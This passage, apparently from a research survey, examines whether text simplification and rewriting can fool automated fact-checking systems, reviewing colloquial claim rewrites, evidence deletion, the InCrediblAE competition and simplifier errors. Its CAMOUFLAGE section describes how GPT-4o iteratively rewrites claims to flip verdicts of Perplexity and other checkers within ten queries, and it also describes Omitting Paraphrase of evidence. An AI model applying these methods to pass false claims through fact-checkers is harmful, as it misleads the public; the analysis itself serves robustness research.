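Unlike the classifiers in BODEGA, a working fact-checking system has to find the evidence itself, so a rewrite can change the verdict by affecting either the search for evidence or the judgment that follows. Liu and colleagues survey 53 attacks on such systems. Of these, 38 alter or invent claims, 13 alter or invent evidence, and two create new claim-evidence pairs. An attacker could simplify either the claim or the evidence, with quite different effects.

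### One claim, two chances to fail

One FEVER claim is that *Kung Fu Panda* was released in theaters in 2006. The film came out in 2008, so the correct verdict is "refuted". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, turned the claim into a casual remark: "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006." As an invented example, the evidence collection might contain the sentence "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in June 2008".

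Retrieval, where the system searches for relevant passages, is the first step that can fail. Many search tools rank passages by the words they share with the claim. The evidence sentence contains seven of the eight different words in the original claim, but only four of the eleven in the casual version. The casual version still includes the page's title, so the tool may well find the right page, but "it" and "you" also match the titles of other Wikipedia pages.

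The classifier can also fail when it compares the claim with the evidence. Even with the right sentence, the classifier has to connect "it" with the film and "came out" with "released" before it can detect that 2006 conflicts with 2008. If it misses one of these links, it may answer "not enough info", or "supported" because the title matches.

When retrieval fails, "not enough info" is the correct answer for the passages the classifier received, even though the system as a whole has failed. This helps an attacker if the platform acts only on refuted claims, because an undecided claim then gets through just as a supported one does. The attacker gains very little if the platform sends undecided claims to a human fact-checker.

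### Casual claims

Kim and colleagues' casual claims are the BART rewrites mentioned earlier. BART generated several hundred versions of each FEVER claim. Filters then removed near-copies, versions that had lost the claim's names, and versions whose meaning seemed to differ. This left about 6% of the versions. A final filter kept up to three of these per claim that were hard to distinguish from real conversation.

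The meaning filter accepts rewrites that say less than the original claim. It requires the rewrite to follow from the original, but in the other direction it checks only that the rewrite doesn't contradict the original. The *Kung Fu Panda* rewrite, for example, no longer mentions theaters. A simplification that drops a detail could also pass.

These rewrites are not simplifications. They average 11.1 words, compared with 8.2 for the originals, and many contain filler such as "yeah" and "you know". But in three of the paper's six example pairs, the rewrite splits one sentence into two and starts the second with "it", as simplifiers often do.

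The retrieval results depend heavily on the search tool. The fall from 90% to 72.2% mentioned earlier was for WikiAPI, which matches words in the claim to Wikipedia pages. With Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which compares numerical representations of meaning, the figure fell only from 84.0% to 79.6%.

For casual claims, WikiAPI often returned pages whose titles matched pronouns or filler words. The ten pages it returned most often include those for "It", "I", "You", "He", "That" and "They", two called "Yes" (a band and an album), and one for a novel called *There There*. A simplifier wouldn't add "yes" or "there there", but it does produce pronouns when it splits sentences. It may also drop names, which Kim and colleagues' filters were designed to prevent. Simplification could therefore cause a larger fall than the 17.8 points, though a simplifier that keeps the names and adds no filler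 should do much less harm.

To separate retrieval from comparison, the researchers also ran the classifiers with the correct evidence supplied. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Evidence | Classifier | Original claims | Casual claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | BERT | 69.7 | 57.3 | −12.4 |
| Supplied | CorefBERT | 77.5 | 67.7 | −9.8 |
| Found by WikiAPI | BERT | 67.5 | 53.2 | −14.3 |
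| Found by WikiAPI | CorefBERT | 73.8 | 60.9 | −12.9 |
| Found by DPR | BERT | 62.9 | 51.2 | −11.7 |
| Found by DPR | CorefBERT | 61.1 | 61.0 | −0.1 |

CorefBERT is BERT with extra training in working out what pronouns refer to. Its result with DPR is odd, mainly because its accuracy on the original claims was so low.

Kim and colleagues call document retrieval the weakest spot in the system, which is fair for WikiAPI's search results, but most of the wrong verdicts have other causes. With CorefBERT and WikiAPI, accuracy fell by 12.9 points. It fell by 9.8 points even when the evidence was correct, so poorer retrieval explains only about 3 points of the loss. With BERT, it explains about 2 of the 14.3 points lost. On casual claims, DPR found more of the right documents than WikiAPI, but CorefBERT's accuracy was almost the same with both.

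The losses in the comparison may not all be due to style. When people labelled a sample of the casual claims using the correct evidence, they gave the expected label 82% of the time, compared with 96% for original FEVER claims. This 14-point difference is about as large as the drops in the table. Three annotators later chose the best version of each supported or refuted claim in the test set, which should have removed many bad rewrites there. The training data had no such check, though, and a classifier learns less from data with wrong labels.

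The experiment is also an easier test than an attack would be, because the researchers trained each system on casual claims before testing it on them. DPR could learn from this training that filler words don't matter. A system trained only on encyclopedic sentences would probably have done worse.

### Why finding the evidence matters so much

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested more recent systems on four sets of claims. When they gave two Llama 3.1 models the correct evidence in place of what a search tool had found, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset. This gives an idea of how much a failed search can reduce accuracy, but it is not an attack test because they didn't rewrite anything.

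The worst retrieval was on ClimateCheck, a set of claims about climate from social media, which systems have to check against 394,269 scientific abstracts. The claims and their correct evidence have very few words in common. Usmanova and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = words in both texts ÷ different words in either text

The average was 0.047 on ClimateCheck and between 0.087 and 0.122 on the other three sets. The best search method tested found only about 12% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results.

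Both Llama models labelled ClimateCheck claims less accurately with poor search results than with no evidence. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 53.9% of the claims correctly from the claim alone but only 34.5%, about the level of guessing, after reading the search results. The smaller Llama model fell from 52.6% to 28.2%. The systems that came first and second in a 2025 fact-checking competition scored 39.7% and 37.0%. A simple statistical classifier that used only the words of the claim scored 60.2%, so a claim's wording reveals a good deal about its label.

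This suggests how simplification could do damage when the evidence is technical. If a simplifier changes "myocardial infarction" to "heart attack" in a claim, a search tool that matches words may miss the abstracts that refute it. Plainer words could also help the search by bringing a claim closer to the wording of a news report or health leaflet. ClimateCheck doesn't prove that informal wording causes the problem, because its evidence collection is also far larger than the others. A proper test would keep the collection fixed and change only the wording of the claims.

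Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is well behind today's leading models. Usmanova and colleagues repeated part of the test with a leading closed model, and retrieved evidence again gave worse results than the claim alone, so a stronger model evidently doesn't remove the dependence on search. They also tried a system that searches repeatedly, which did better than a single search on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with web evidence. Its results were still far below those with correct evidence.

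Most evidence on small edits to claims comes from older and smaller language models. Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark with 17 kinds of edits, including synonyms and more general terms. The Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models tested on it were all vulnerable. The most harmful edits included typos, redundant repetition and phonetic misspellings, which a simplifier does not introduce on purpose.

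### CAMOUFLAGE

The attack in *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) works under conditions close to those of an ordinary user. It receives only the system's true-or-false verdict on a claim, and it can submit at most 10 versions of each claim.

GPT-4o rewrites the whole claim, and automatic checks compare the rewrite with the original. If the rewrite fails a check or doesn't change the verdict, a second instance of GPT-4o identifies the problem and revises the first instance's instructions. The attack stops when a rewrite passes the checks and changes the verdict, or after ten attempts.

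The preprint reports results on 500 political statements from LIAR-New, a collection taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Two of the targets, Verifact and ICL, are based on academic designs and use Google searches to find evidence. Verifact uses GPT-4o-mini to judge the claim, and ICL uses a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The targets also include ClaimBuster, a public service maintained by researchers, and Perplexity, a commercial service that searches the web.

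| System | Accuracy on original claims | Success rate, CAMOUFLAGE | Success rate, best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 19.95% | 1.16% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 40.34% | 2.18% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 30.35% | 3.90% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 97.02% | 26.56% |

The success rates count only claims that the system had labelled correctly before the attack. For Perplexity, the attack succeeded on about 86 of 431 such claims.

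The four CAMOUFLAGE results average 46.92%, or 30.2% without ClaimBuster. ClaimBuster can also answer that it does not have enough information, which Bethany and Chiang count as wrong because the claims should be checkable. They report that it often gave this answer for the rewritten claims, so many of the 97% may be claims that ClaimBuster could no longer decide, rather than false claims that it accepted as true.

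The paper compares CAMOUFLAGE's average of 46.92% with "at most 26.56%" for earlier attacks, but the second figure is a single best result, achieved by CLARE on ClaimBuster. CLARE averaged only 8.1% over the four systems, so comparing averages favours CAMOUFLAGE even more.

However, the earlier attacks were at a serious disadvantage because they need a score to guide their word or character replacements, and the four systems don't provide one. Bethany and Chiang trained a version of RoBERTa on political claims as a substitute, used its scores to guide the attacks, and then tried the results on the real systems. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but it does provide some evidence on transfer-based attacks, since changes that worked against the substitute rarely worked against systems that look up evidence.

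With fixed instructions, CAMOUFLAGE averaged a 41.4% success rate. Revising the instructions after each failure, with all previous attempts available, added about 5.5 percentage points. An attacker could therefore get most of the benefit by repeatedly asking a language model for a rewrite with the same instructions.

Repeated attempts also give chance more opportunities. A system that searches the live web and uses a language model may not always give the same answer to the same claim. If it changes its answer at random with probability *p* on each query, the chance of at least one change in ten queries is

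1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

With *p* at 2.2%, this comes to 20%, about the same as the result for Perplexity. The low success rates of the earlier attacks suggest that the answers were steadier than that, but those attacks may not have used all ten queries. Submitting each original claim ten times would show how steady the answers are.

The paper doesn't separate false claims that passed as true from true claims that the system began to reject. About 85% of the statements in LIAR-New are false, so most successful attacks on Perplexity and Verifact probably made false claims pass as true. This imbalance also makes the accuracy figures look better than they are. A system that called every claim in LIAR-New false would be right about 85% of the time, and only Perplexity did better than that.

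The results also don't show whether search or comparison failed. An attacker doesn't need to know, but without that information the results are hard to relate to simplification, which might affect only one stage.

### Did the claims keep their meaning?

A CAMOUFLAGE rewrite has to pass four checks. Two are numerical measures of similarity. For the other two, GPT-4o-mini is asked whether the core meaning is unchanged and whether the text is coherent.

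Bethany and Chiang set the minimum similarity scores based on how three graduate students rated 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. Together with the GPT-4o-mini checks, these minimums rejected every pair that the students had rejected, but that is partly because they were chosen to fit those 200 pairs. The abstract says that human studies validated the equivalence of the rewrites, which is true only indirectly, because the students didn't rate the successful attacks from the main experiment.

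The students' definition of preserved meaning was also lenient, since it let a rewrite change the wording, style or level of detail as long as it kept the fundamental idea. But the truth of a political claim can depend on a detail. The students agreed perfectly about coherence but less well about meaning, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

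Another reason for doubt is that the successful rewrites contain more words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially" than the originals. "The senator reportedly took the money" can be true when "The senator took the money" is false, so a system that changes its verdict because of the added word may be right. The rewrite might still satisfy an attacker, since many readers would remember the accusation and overlook the "reportedly".

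### Harder to read, not easier

The paper's discussion of readability contains a confusing slip. The Flesch reading ease score rises as a text gets easier:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Bethany and Chiang's tables show that the successful rewrites were harder to read than the original claims. The rewrites' Flesch reading ease scores averaged between 39.58 and 43.48, depending on the target, compared with 64.40 for the originals. The paper's section on defences contradicts this by referring to the "increased Flesch reading ease scores" of the rewritten claims, which would mean they were easier to read, but the rest of the paper describes them as harder, roughly at college level. The rewrites were also longer, averaging 132 to 159 characters, compared with 103 for the originals.

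CAMOUFLAGE thus moves claims away from plain language, whereas a simplifier would normally raise the readability score by shortening sentences and choosing words with fewer syllables. The results show that free rewriting can change the verdicts of evidence-based systems within ten queries, but they don't show whether simplification can. If difficult wording is what confuses these systems, simplification should be a weaker attack. Bethany and Chiang used it as a defence, with some success.

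Reading difficulty may not be why the attack worked, though. The instructions asked GPT-4o to add subtle complexities, so even the rewrites that failed were probably harder to read than the originals. The paper compares successful rewrites only with the original claims. Testing whether difficulty helps would require comparing successful rewrites with unsuccessful ones, or asking for simple rewrites under the same limits and seeing how many succeed.

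### Removing words from the evidence

A simplifier could also rewrite the passage that refutes a false claim. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed the same kinds of material that MUSS and ACCESS dropped in the earlier examples, though without using a simplifier. Their program deleted whole sentences from the evidence, or grammatically optional parts of sentences, such as adverbs, dates, numbers, prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses. It kept the evidence fluent and didn't change the claim.

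One claim in the study is that North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978. The evidence describes it as a state in Southeast Asia "which existed from 1945 to 1976". Without that clause, the sentence is still grammatical and true but no longer refutes the claim. Another claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence supports only the weaker claim that he revised it.

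Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on three datasets of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence. They took cases that all three models had labelled correctly with the full evidence and deleted part of that evidence. They then grouped the cases by whether the models still classified the evidence as sufficient, and sampled 1,000 from each group. Human annotators judged whether the remaining evidence was enough to decide each claim.

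| After the deletion | Annotators found the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|
| All three models still found it sufficient | 430 of 1,000 |
| The models disagreed | 823 of 1,000 |
| All three models found it insufficient | 972 of 1,000 |

The models were nearly always right when they all flagged a gap in the evidence, but wrong in 43% of the sampled cases when none of them did. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from each group, so deleting words from evidence at random would give different rates.

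In most of the 430 cases, the program had removed a whole sentence. Among the removals that the models did not detect, the annotators found the evidence insufficient in 275 of 400 cases (69%) where a whole sentence was missing, compared with 155 of 600 (26%) where only part of one was. The 26% figure is more relevant to MUSS, which works on short passages, while a language model that condenses a whole article might well drop entire sentences.

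The models' ability to recognise insufficient evidence depended heavily on what had been deleted. They recognised it only 21% of the time when a needed adverb or adverbial phrase was missing, but 63% of the time when a date was missing. Missing subordinate clauses were the second hardest to detect, and missing numbers the second easiest. Missing dates are probably easier to detect because claims often contain a date, which the model can look for in the evidence.

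To explain the failures, the researchers suggest that a model may have relied on patterns in the claim, such as the cue words in FEVER, or on facts it had learned from Wikipedia before training on the task. In either case, it reached its original verdict without needing the part that the program deleted.

### When the verdict ought to change

If a deletion removes the only words in the evidence that refute a claim, the correct label changes from "refuted" to "not enough info", whereas most tests of rewriting treat a changed verdict as an error. A model that still predicts "refuted" may be right that the claim is false, but its prediction isn't based on the evidence provided. The prediction change rate would make that model look robust and would penalise one that correctly changed its label. A classifier trained on BODEGA's version of FEVER couldn't predict "not enough info", because that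 version has only two labels.

The correct verdict after simplification can depend on whether a detail is lost from the claim or from the evidence. In the *Kung Fu Panda* example, if a simplifier deletes "in 2006" from the claim, the remaining statement that the film was released in theaters is true, so the verdict should change from "refuted" to "supported". If it instead deletes "in June 2008" from the evidence and leaves the claim unchanged, the evidence no longer includes the release date, so the verdict should change to "not enough info".

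Simplifying the evidence is more useful to an attacker than simplifying a claim until its false part is gone. A claim without its false part no longer spreads the falsehood, whereas simplifying the evidence leaves the false claim unchanged and removes the reason for rejecting it. This attack can therefore succeed even when a classifier correctly compares the claim with the evidence it receives, and may fail against a classifier that ignores the evidence.

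### Who can change the evidence

Attackers can rewrite the claims in their own posts without special access, but to rewrite the evidence they need some control over what the system reads. If it uses Wikipedia, they could edit the relevant article, but the edit would have to survive until the system next updated its copy. If it searches the open web, they can publish a new page, but that doesn't remove the original from the search results. If it uses a private database, they would have to break in or get help from an insider.

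Adding a simplified page is much easier for an attacker than replacing the original, but much less useful, because a system that also finds the full version still has the evidence it needs. Atanasova and colleagues supplied the altered evidence directly in their main tests, so their results apply to a system that has received a damaged passage and no better evidence.

Liu and colleagues describe a more deliberate attack of this type, called Omitting Paraphrase. It uses a language model to paraphrase evidence while leaving out the parts that matter for a particular claim. According to the survey, one fact-checking system still retrieved 54.4% of the altered evidence, and verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" changed to "not enough info". A general simplifier has no access to the claim, so it would remove those parts only by accident, which is more likely if they are modifiers or subordinate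 clauses.

The same damage can happen without an attacker. A fact-checking system may shorten or simplify long documents so that its classifier can process them. If it does this before comparing them with the claim, it could delete a date or an adverb that would have refuted the claim.

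## Human judgements of whether the meaning survives

Rewriting a false claim can remove a date or an adverb as easily as rewriting the evidence can, and similarity formulas often fail to detect this. Some researchers have therefore asked people to compare attacked texts with the originals. In InCrediblAE, the 2024 competition in attacking misinformation classifiers, the human ratings nearly reversed the automatic ranking.

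### How InCrediblAE collected its ratings

Six teams attacked classifiers for five tasks, the four in BODEGA and one on tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. Each task had three classifiers: a BiLSTM, BERT, and a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks. The organisers kept the RoBERTa model secret until a week before the deadline. The leaderboard averaged each team's BODEGA scores over the 15 combinations of task and classifier.

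Przybyła and colleagues, who organised the competition, then drew 100 successful attacks at random from each team's entry. All 600 targeted RoBERTa on the fact-checking task. They chose this task because even a small edit to a claim can change its meaning and its correct label, so automatic similarity measures are especially likely to be wrong.

The raters saw the original and the altered text together, with the differences highlighted. They judged whether the altered text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One competitor and one organiser rated each pair, and another organiser settled disagreements.

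The instructions included an example of each of the first two labels. Changing "fictional setting" to "fictional background" in a passage about Middle-earth preserves the meaning, but changing "Carol Danvers is a real person" to "Carol Danvers is a fictional person" does not. Carol Danvers is a comic-book character, so the second edit makes a false claim true, and a classifier would be right to change its verdict.

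The first two raters agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the final ratings, 289 of the 600 texts had kept their meaning. If the other two labels are combined, chance agreement is about 50%, so a kappa of 0.52 means that the raters agreed on about 76% of the pairs. With three separate labels, agreement would be a little lower. The raters therefore disagreed on about a quarter or more of the texts, even though they were comparing short passages with the changes marked.

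### The ranking turns over

The table gives the results for fact-checking with RoBERTa, the combination the raters judged. The last column estimates how often an attack changed the verdict while preserving the meaning. It is the share of verdicts that changed multiplied by the share of successful attacks that preserved the meaning. The teams are in leaderboard order.

| Team | Main method | BODEGA score | Verdicts changed | Meaning kept | Changed and kept |
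|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Several word-replacing attacks in turn | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | BeamAttack | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Word replacement | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters or word replacement | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

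After this adjustment, OpenFact fell from first on the leaderboard to second to last, and TextTrojaners fell from second to last place. SINAI came last on the leaderboard and changed only half of the verdicts, yet it produced about seven times as many usable attacks as TextTrojaners. It also needed an average of 43 queries per text, compared with 499 for TextTrojaners.

With 100 rated texts, a share near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the results don't establish whether MMU_NLP or TurQUaz did better, or how the bottom three teams rank among themselves. The gap between those three and the other teams is far too large to be due to sampling error.

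The BODEGA score failed here because it relies on BLEURT, which measured meaning poorly. BLEURT gave TextTrojaners' successful attacks an average semantic similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for MMU_NLP and 0.75 for TurQUaz. Replacing one year with another leaves nearly all of the sentence unchanged, and BLEURT apparently gives it a high score. Replacing a letter with a look-alike leaves the word the same to a human reader, but a language model may receive an unfamiliar string. BLEURT's scores were therefore probably too high for the first kind of attack and too low for the second.

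Przybyła and colleagues looked at OpenFact's texts and found that the attack had changed key information such as times and places. TextTrojaners' BeamAttack doesn't check that its replacements keep the meaning, and it sometimes deletes words without repairing the grammar. TurQUaz split words by inserting spaces, which left many texts unreadable.

The raters probably noticed the look-alike characters, since the rating tool highlighted every difference, and judged correctly that the sentence still said the same thing. The organisers suggest instead that the raters mistook these characters for the originals. Przybyła and colleagues point out that people may still refuse to trust a post with strangely shaped letters, which the competition didn't measure.

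The reversal may also be specific to fact-checking. Against the same RoBERTa classifier, SINAI changed only 41% of the verdicts on news articles and 10% on rumours, while OpenFact changed 99% and 71%. Replacing a few words in a 700-word article probably changes the meaning less than replacing one word in a single claim, so OpenFact's news attacks might have received much better ratings if anyone had rated them.

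### What the ratings imply for simplification

None of the six teams used a simplifier as its main method. TurQUaz came closest by asking the language models Llama 3 and Mistral to paraphrase the texts, but changing characters worked better, so the team used that for its main entry.

The two highest ratings are therefore very weak evidence about simplification. Replacing a letter with a look-alike leaves every word in place, so it would be surprising if the meaning changed. A simplifier replaces and deletes words, which makes it more like the three attacks that kept the meaning in 7% to 14% of cases. But those attacks searched for any word that would change the verdict, while a simplifier is meant to choose one with the same meaning. The share of cases in which it keeps the meaning could fall almost anywhere between the two groups, and only a test could determine where.

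### A preference is not a rate

TREPAT, the attack that searches through a language model's rewrites, is closer to simplification than any of the competition's main methods. Przybyła and colleagues asked two linguists to compare its output with the best competing attack's output for each task and classifier. The best competing attack was one of the two versions of BERT-ATTACK in 15 of the 16 combinations and BeamAttack in the other.

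The human evaluation covered a random 20% of the cases in which both attacks had succeeded, 350 texts in all. For each one, a linguist saw the original and the two altered versions, in random order and without being told which attack had produced which. The linguist chose the version that better preserved the meaning and the one that sounded more natural. "Both" and "neither" were possible answers, but the instructions asked for a clear choice even when the difference was small.

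| Task | Texts compared | TREPAT preferred for meaning | TREPAT preferred for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| Biased news | 44 | 75% | 59% |

The linguists judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better than its competitor in 64% to 75% of the cases with a clear choice, depending on the task. These percentages compare the two attacks and don't show how often TREPAT preserved the meaning of a text. If TREPAT had kept the meaning of only 20 texts in every 100, and its competitor had kept the meaning of 10, the linguists could still have preferred TREPAT in 70% of cases, because in most of them they would have been choosing the less distorted of two distorted texts.

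One of the paper's examples is the claim that Sleipnir, the horse in Norse mythology, has eight legs. BERT-ATTACK changed "eight legs" to "six legs", and TREPAT changed it to "eight hooves!". TREPAT's version is better because it keeps the number, but the linguists didn't have to judge whether it makes the same claim.

Two linguists independently rated a quarter of the texts. When both made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Since the versions appeared in random order, two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. Correcting for this on the same scale as kappa gives about 0.50 for meaning and 0.26 for naturalness. The score for meaning is close to InCrediblAE's 0.52, while the score for naturalness suggests that people have rather different ideas of what sounds natural.

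The sample also excludes texts on which only TREPAT succeeded. These may have been harder to attack and needed heavier rewriting, so the preferences could favour TREPAT more than they would across all its successes.

TREPAT's typical errors differ from those of word-replacing attacks such as BERT-ATTACK. TREPAT tends to repeat words, as in "an american 1986 american movie" or "belief beliefs", and sometimes inserts a phrase where it doesn't belong. In one fact-checking text, it added "movie debut" to the evidence about a film, which was clumsy but mostly harmless, while BERT-ATTACK changed the film's age from 8 years to 1. In a propaganda sentence about the *Guardian*, TREPAT kept the newspaper's name but added an ungrammatical "it", while BERT-ATTACK replaced the name with "forward".

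These repetitions probably explain why the linguists found TREPAT's output less natural on fact-checking. They may arise partly because TREPAT splits a rewrite into pieces and applies only some of them. A complete simplification should contain less repetition, but it can lose more information because it can include the word deletions that TREPAT discards.

### What simplifiers get wrong

Readers have checked the output of simplifiers much more often than that of attacks. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, asked crowdworkers whether the simplified sentence inserted, deleted or altered facts. Three workers compared each original with its simplification, and the majority decided the rating. An error counted as serious if it changed the main idea and as minor otherwise.

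The table gives the percentages of sentence pairs with minor and serious errors, in that order. The first two rows cover pairs from datasets used to train and test simplifiers. The other rows cover the output of ACCESS, the system whose controls MUSS adopted, and T5, a general language model fine-tuned to simplify text.

| Simplified text | Inserted | Deleted | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela pairs | 20.2 / 11.1 | 40.8 / 42.9 | 3.8 / 0.8 |
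| WikiLarge pairs | 6.3 / 0.3 | 18.0 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 0.9 |
| ACCESS, WikiLarge | 8.2 / 0.9 | 34.9 / 5.7 | 18.6 / 8.2 |
| T5, WikiLarge | 1.6 / 0.8 | 14.4 / 3.2 | 1.6 / 0.0 |
| T5, Newsela | 9.6 / 7.0 | 43.7 / 26.9 | 5.9 / 0.0 |

The Newsela row matters for the 2024 study by Anschütz and colleagues, which assumed that simplified sentences meant the same as the originals. The study reported that up to half of a classifier's predictions changed on Newsela sentences. Devaraj and colleagues examined only the simplest versions of Newsela sentences and found that 42.9% had lost the main idea. Newsela's editors rewrote whole articles, so the missing information may appear in a neighbouring sentence, but a classifier that receives one sentence at a time can't use it. Missing content may therefore explain many of the changed predictions, at least at the strongest level of simplification.

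ACCESS altered facts much more often than its training pairs did. Between about 8% and 15% of its outputs lost the main idea in some way, depending on how much the serious errors overlap, and about another 2% were gibberish. T5 did far better on WikiLarge, but that may be because it changed the text less. Its SARI score there was 34.9, compared with 49.7 for ACCESS.

The study didn't include MUSS. MUSS may well make fewer of these mistakes than ACCESS, because its underlying model, BART, has had much more general training. But MUSS's developers reported the same kinds of errors, especially with names.

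Minor errors can't be ignored either, because the scale measures how much of the main idea is left. A false claim may have a true main idea and a false detail. A simplifier that drops that detail removes the misinformation but makes only a minor error on this scale.

### Errors by language models

Newer simplifiers still lose facts. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* examines sentences from scientific abstracts that language models simplified for a 2024 competition. Ten people made its 2,659 annotations, recording lost information in 19.56% of cases, a contradiction of the source in 13.54%, and a concept made too general in 11.51%.

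In one of its examples, the finding that aspirin reduces the risk of heart attack in patients over 50, but not in younger people, is simplified to "It reduces the risk of heart attack." The new sentence is fluent and easy to read, but it omits the name of the drug, the age limit and the negative result.

The percentages are not reliable to two decimal places. Five annotators rated a separate set of 104 simplifications, and their agreement on contradictions and other errors of information was almost no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.02). One annotator answered consistently on only 56% of the repeated items. Scientific abstracts are difficult for non-specialists, and deciding whether a simplification contradicts its source requires understanding both.

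*Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) had two annotators rate whole documents simplified by Gemini 2.0, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3. Their kappa was 0.73 for meaning preservation, higher than for grammar or simplicity. This can't be ranked against InCrediblAE's 0.52 because the scales and texts differ, but it suggests that raters can judge meaning fairly consistently when the task suits them.

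Limiting a simplifier to single words reduces the risk of changing the meaning but doesn't remove it. *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (Hayakawa, Bott and Saggion, 2025) tested models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters that replace one difficult word at a time, in five languages. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a larger model's answers raised the share of its English replacements that matched a human suggestion from 28% to 54%. But as in InCrediblAE, a better automatic score didn't guarantee a safer text. Fine-tuning did not reduce harmful replacements, such as those that drastically changed the meaning, and sometimes increased them.

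The model tended to assign low probabilities to harmful replacements, so Hayakawa and colleagues propose rejecting low-probability replacements and keeping the original words. An attacker who wanted to preserve a false claim could use the same filter, but this would leave more of the original wording for the classifier to recognise.

### Asking what a reader learned

All these ratings require people to compare two texts, but readers of misinformation see only one. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) used a reading test instead. Participants read either the original or a simplified version of a paragraph from a news article and answered multiple-choice questions about it. They could also answer that the text didn't support the question or any of the answers.

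The test used 60 paragraphs with three questions each and covered nine simplification systems, including two versions of MUSS. Even with the best of the systems trained on matched pairs of original and simplified text, readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable. The questions were about facts in the original, so in many of these cases the simplifier had probably deleted or garbled the information needed to answer.

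The method can still miss a dropped qualifier. In the paper's example, a robotics expert explains that an "off-the-shelf" drone will crash if it loses radio contact, and the simplified version applies this to drones in general. A reader of either version can correctly answer that the drone will hit the ground, so the question doesn't reveal that the claim has become broader.

A similar test would suit false texts. Readers would see only the simplified version and answer a question with the false claim as one possible answer. If they chose that answer as often as readers of the original did, the falsehood would have survived for the attacker's purposes, even if a side-by-side comparison found small losses of meaning.

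### How a missing qualifier makes a claim true

An invented example shows how a verdict can change for a good reason and still raise an attack's score:

- Evidence: "In 2023 the city closed two of its eleven public libraries."
- Original claim: "The city closed all its public libraries in 2023."
- Simplified claim: "The city closed public libraries in 2023."

The evidence refutes the original claim, because nine libraries stayed open. It supports the simplified claim, because the city closed some libraries. The simplifier removed only the words "all its", which look unimportant but made the original claim false.

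A classifier that compares claims carefully with evidence will change its verdict from "refuted" to "supported", and both answers will be correct. BODEGA would count this as a successful attack. It would also give the attack a high score. The claim and evidence together have about 109 characters, of which the simplifier deleted 8, so the character similarity is about 0.93. If BLEURT gave the pair 0.80, the BODEGA score would be

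1 × 0.80 × 0.93 ≈ 0.74

A second classifier, which has learned only that claims about closed libraries tend to be false, would label both versions "refuted". It would be wrong about the simplified claim but, as with shortened evidence, would look more robust than the careful classifier.

The attacker may still benefit when simplification changes the meaning, because some people who read that the city closed public libraries will assume that it closed all of them, although the sentence doesn't say so. An InCrediblAE rater should mark the meaning as changed, but a reading test might show that many readers came away with the original false belief. Researchers should therefore state which method their success rate is based on.

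Automatic measures detect such changes poorly when the simplifier replaces a fact instead of deleting it. Devaraj and colleagues compared five similarity measures with the crowdworkers' ratings. BERTScore did best on deletions. Its rank correlation with their severity was −0.75, so texts with worse deletions usually scored lower. For altered facts its correlation was only −0.13, and no measure did better than −0.18. BLEURT wasn't among the five, but InCrediblAE suggests it has the same weakness.

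They also trained a RoBERTa model to recognise the errors directly. It reached an F1 of 9.5 out of 100 on serious alterations, after training on only 33 real examples and a set of artificial ones. A current language model would probably do much better, but anyone using one in place of human readers would first have to check it against human ratings of attacks like these.

### What a rate of changed verdicts can show

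The share of verdicts that simplification changes is an upper limit on the share of texts it can get past a classifier with their meaning intact. If it changes 5% of verdicts, at most 5% of texts can meet both conditions. Researchers need human ratings only when the rate is high, because many of the texts that changed the verdict may also have lost their meaning. In InCrediblAE, four attacks changed essentially every fact-checking verdict, but the share that also kept the meaning ranged from 7% to 62%.

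A classifier that works at all should change its verdict more often when simplification has changed a text's meaning, so the texts whose verdicts change are not a random sample. Correcting a high rate of changed verdicts with the simplifier's general record can therefore be badly wrong. An example is multiplying the rate by 0.9 because readers find that the simplifier preserves the meaning of 90% of texts.

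Suppose a simplifier rewrites 1,000 texts and changes the meaning of 100 of them. The classifier changes its verdict on 80 of those 100 and on 45 of the 900 faithful rewrites.

| | Texts | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning changed | 100 | 80 |
| Meaning kept | 900 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 |

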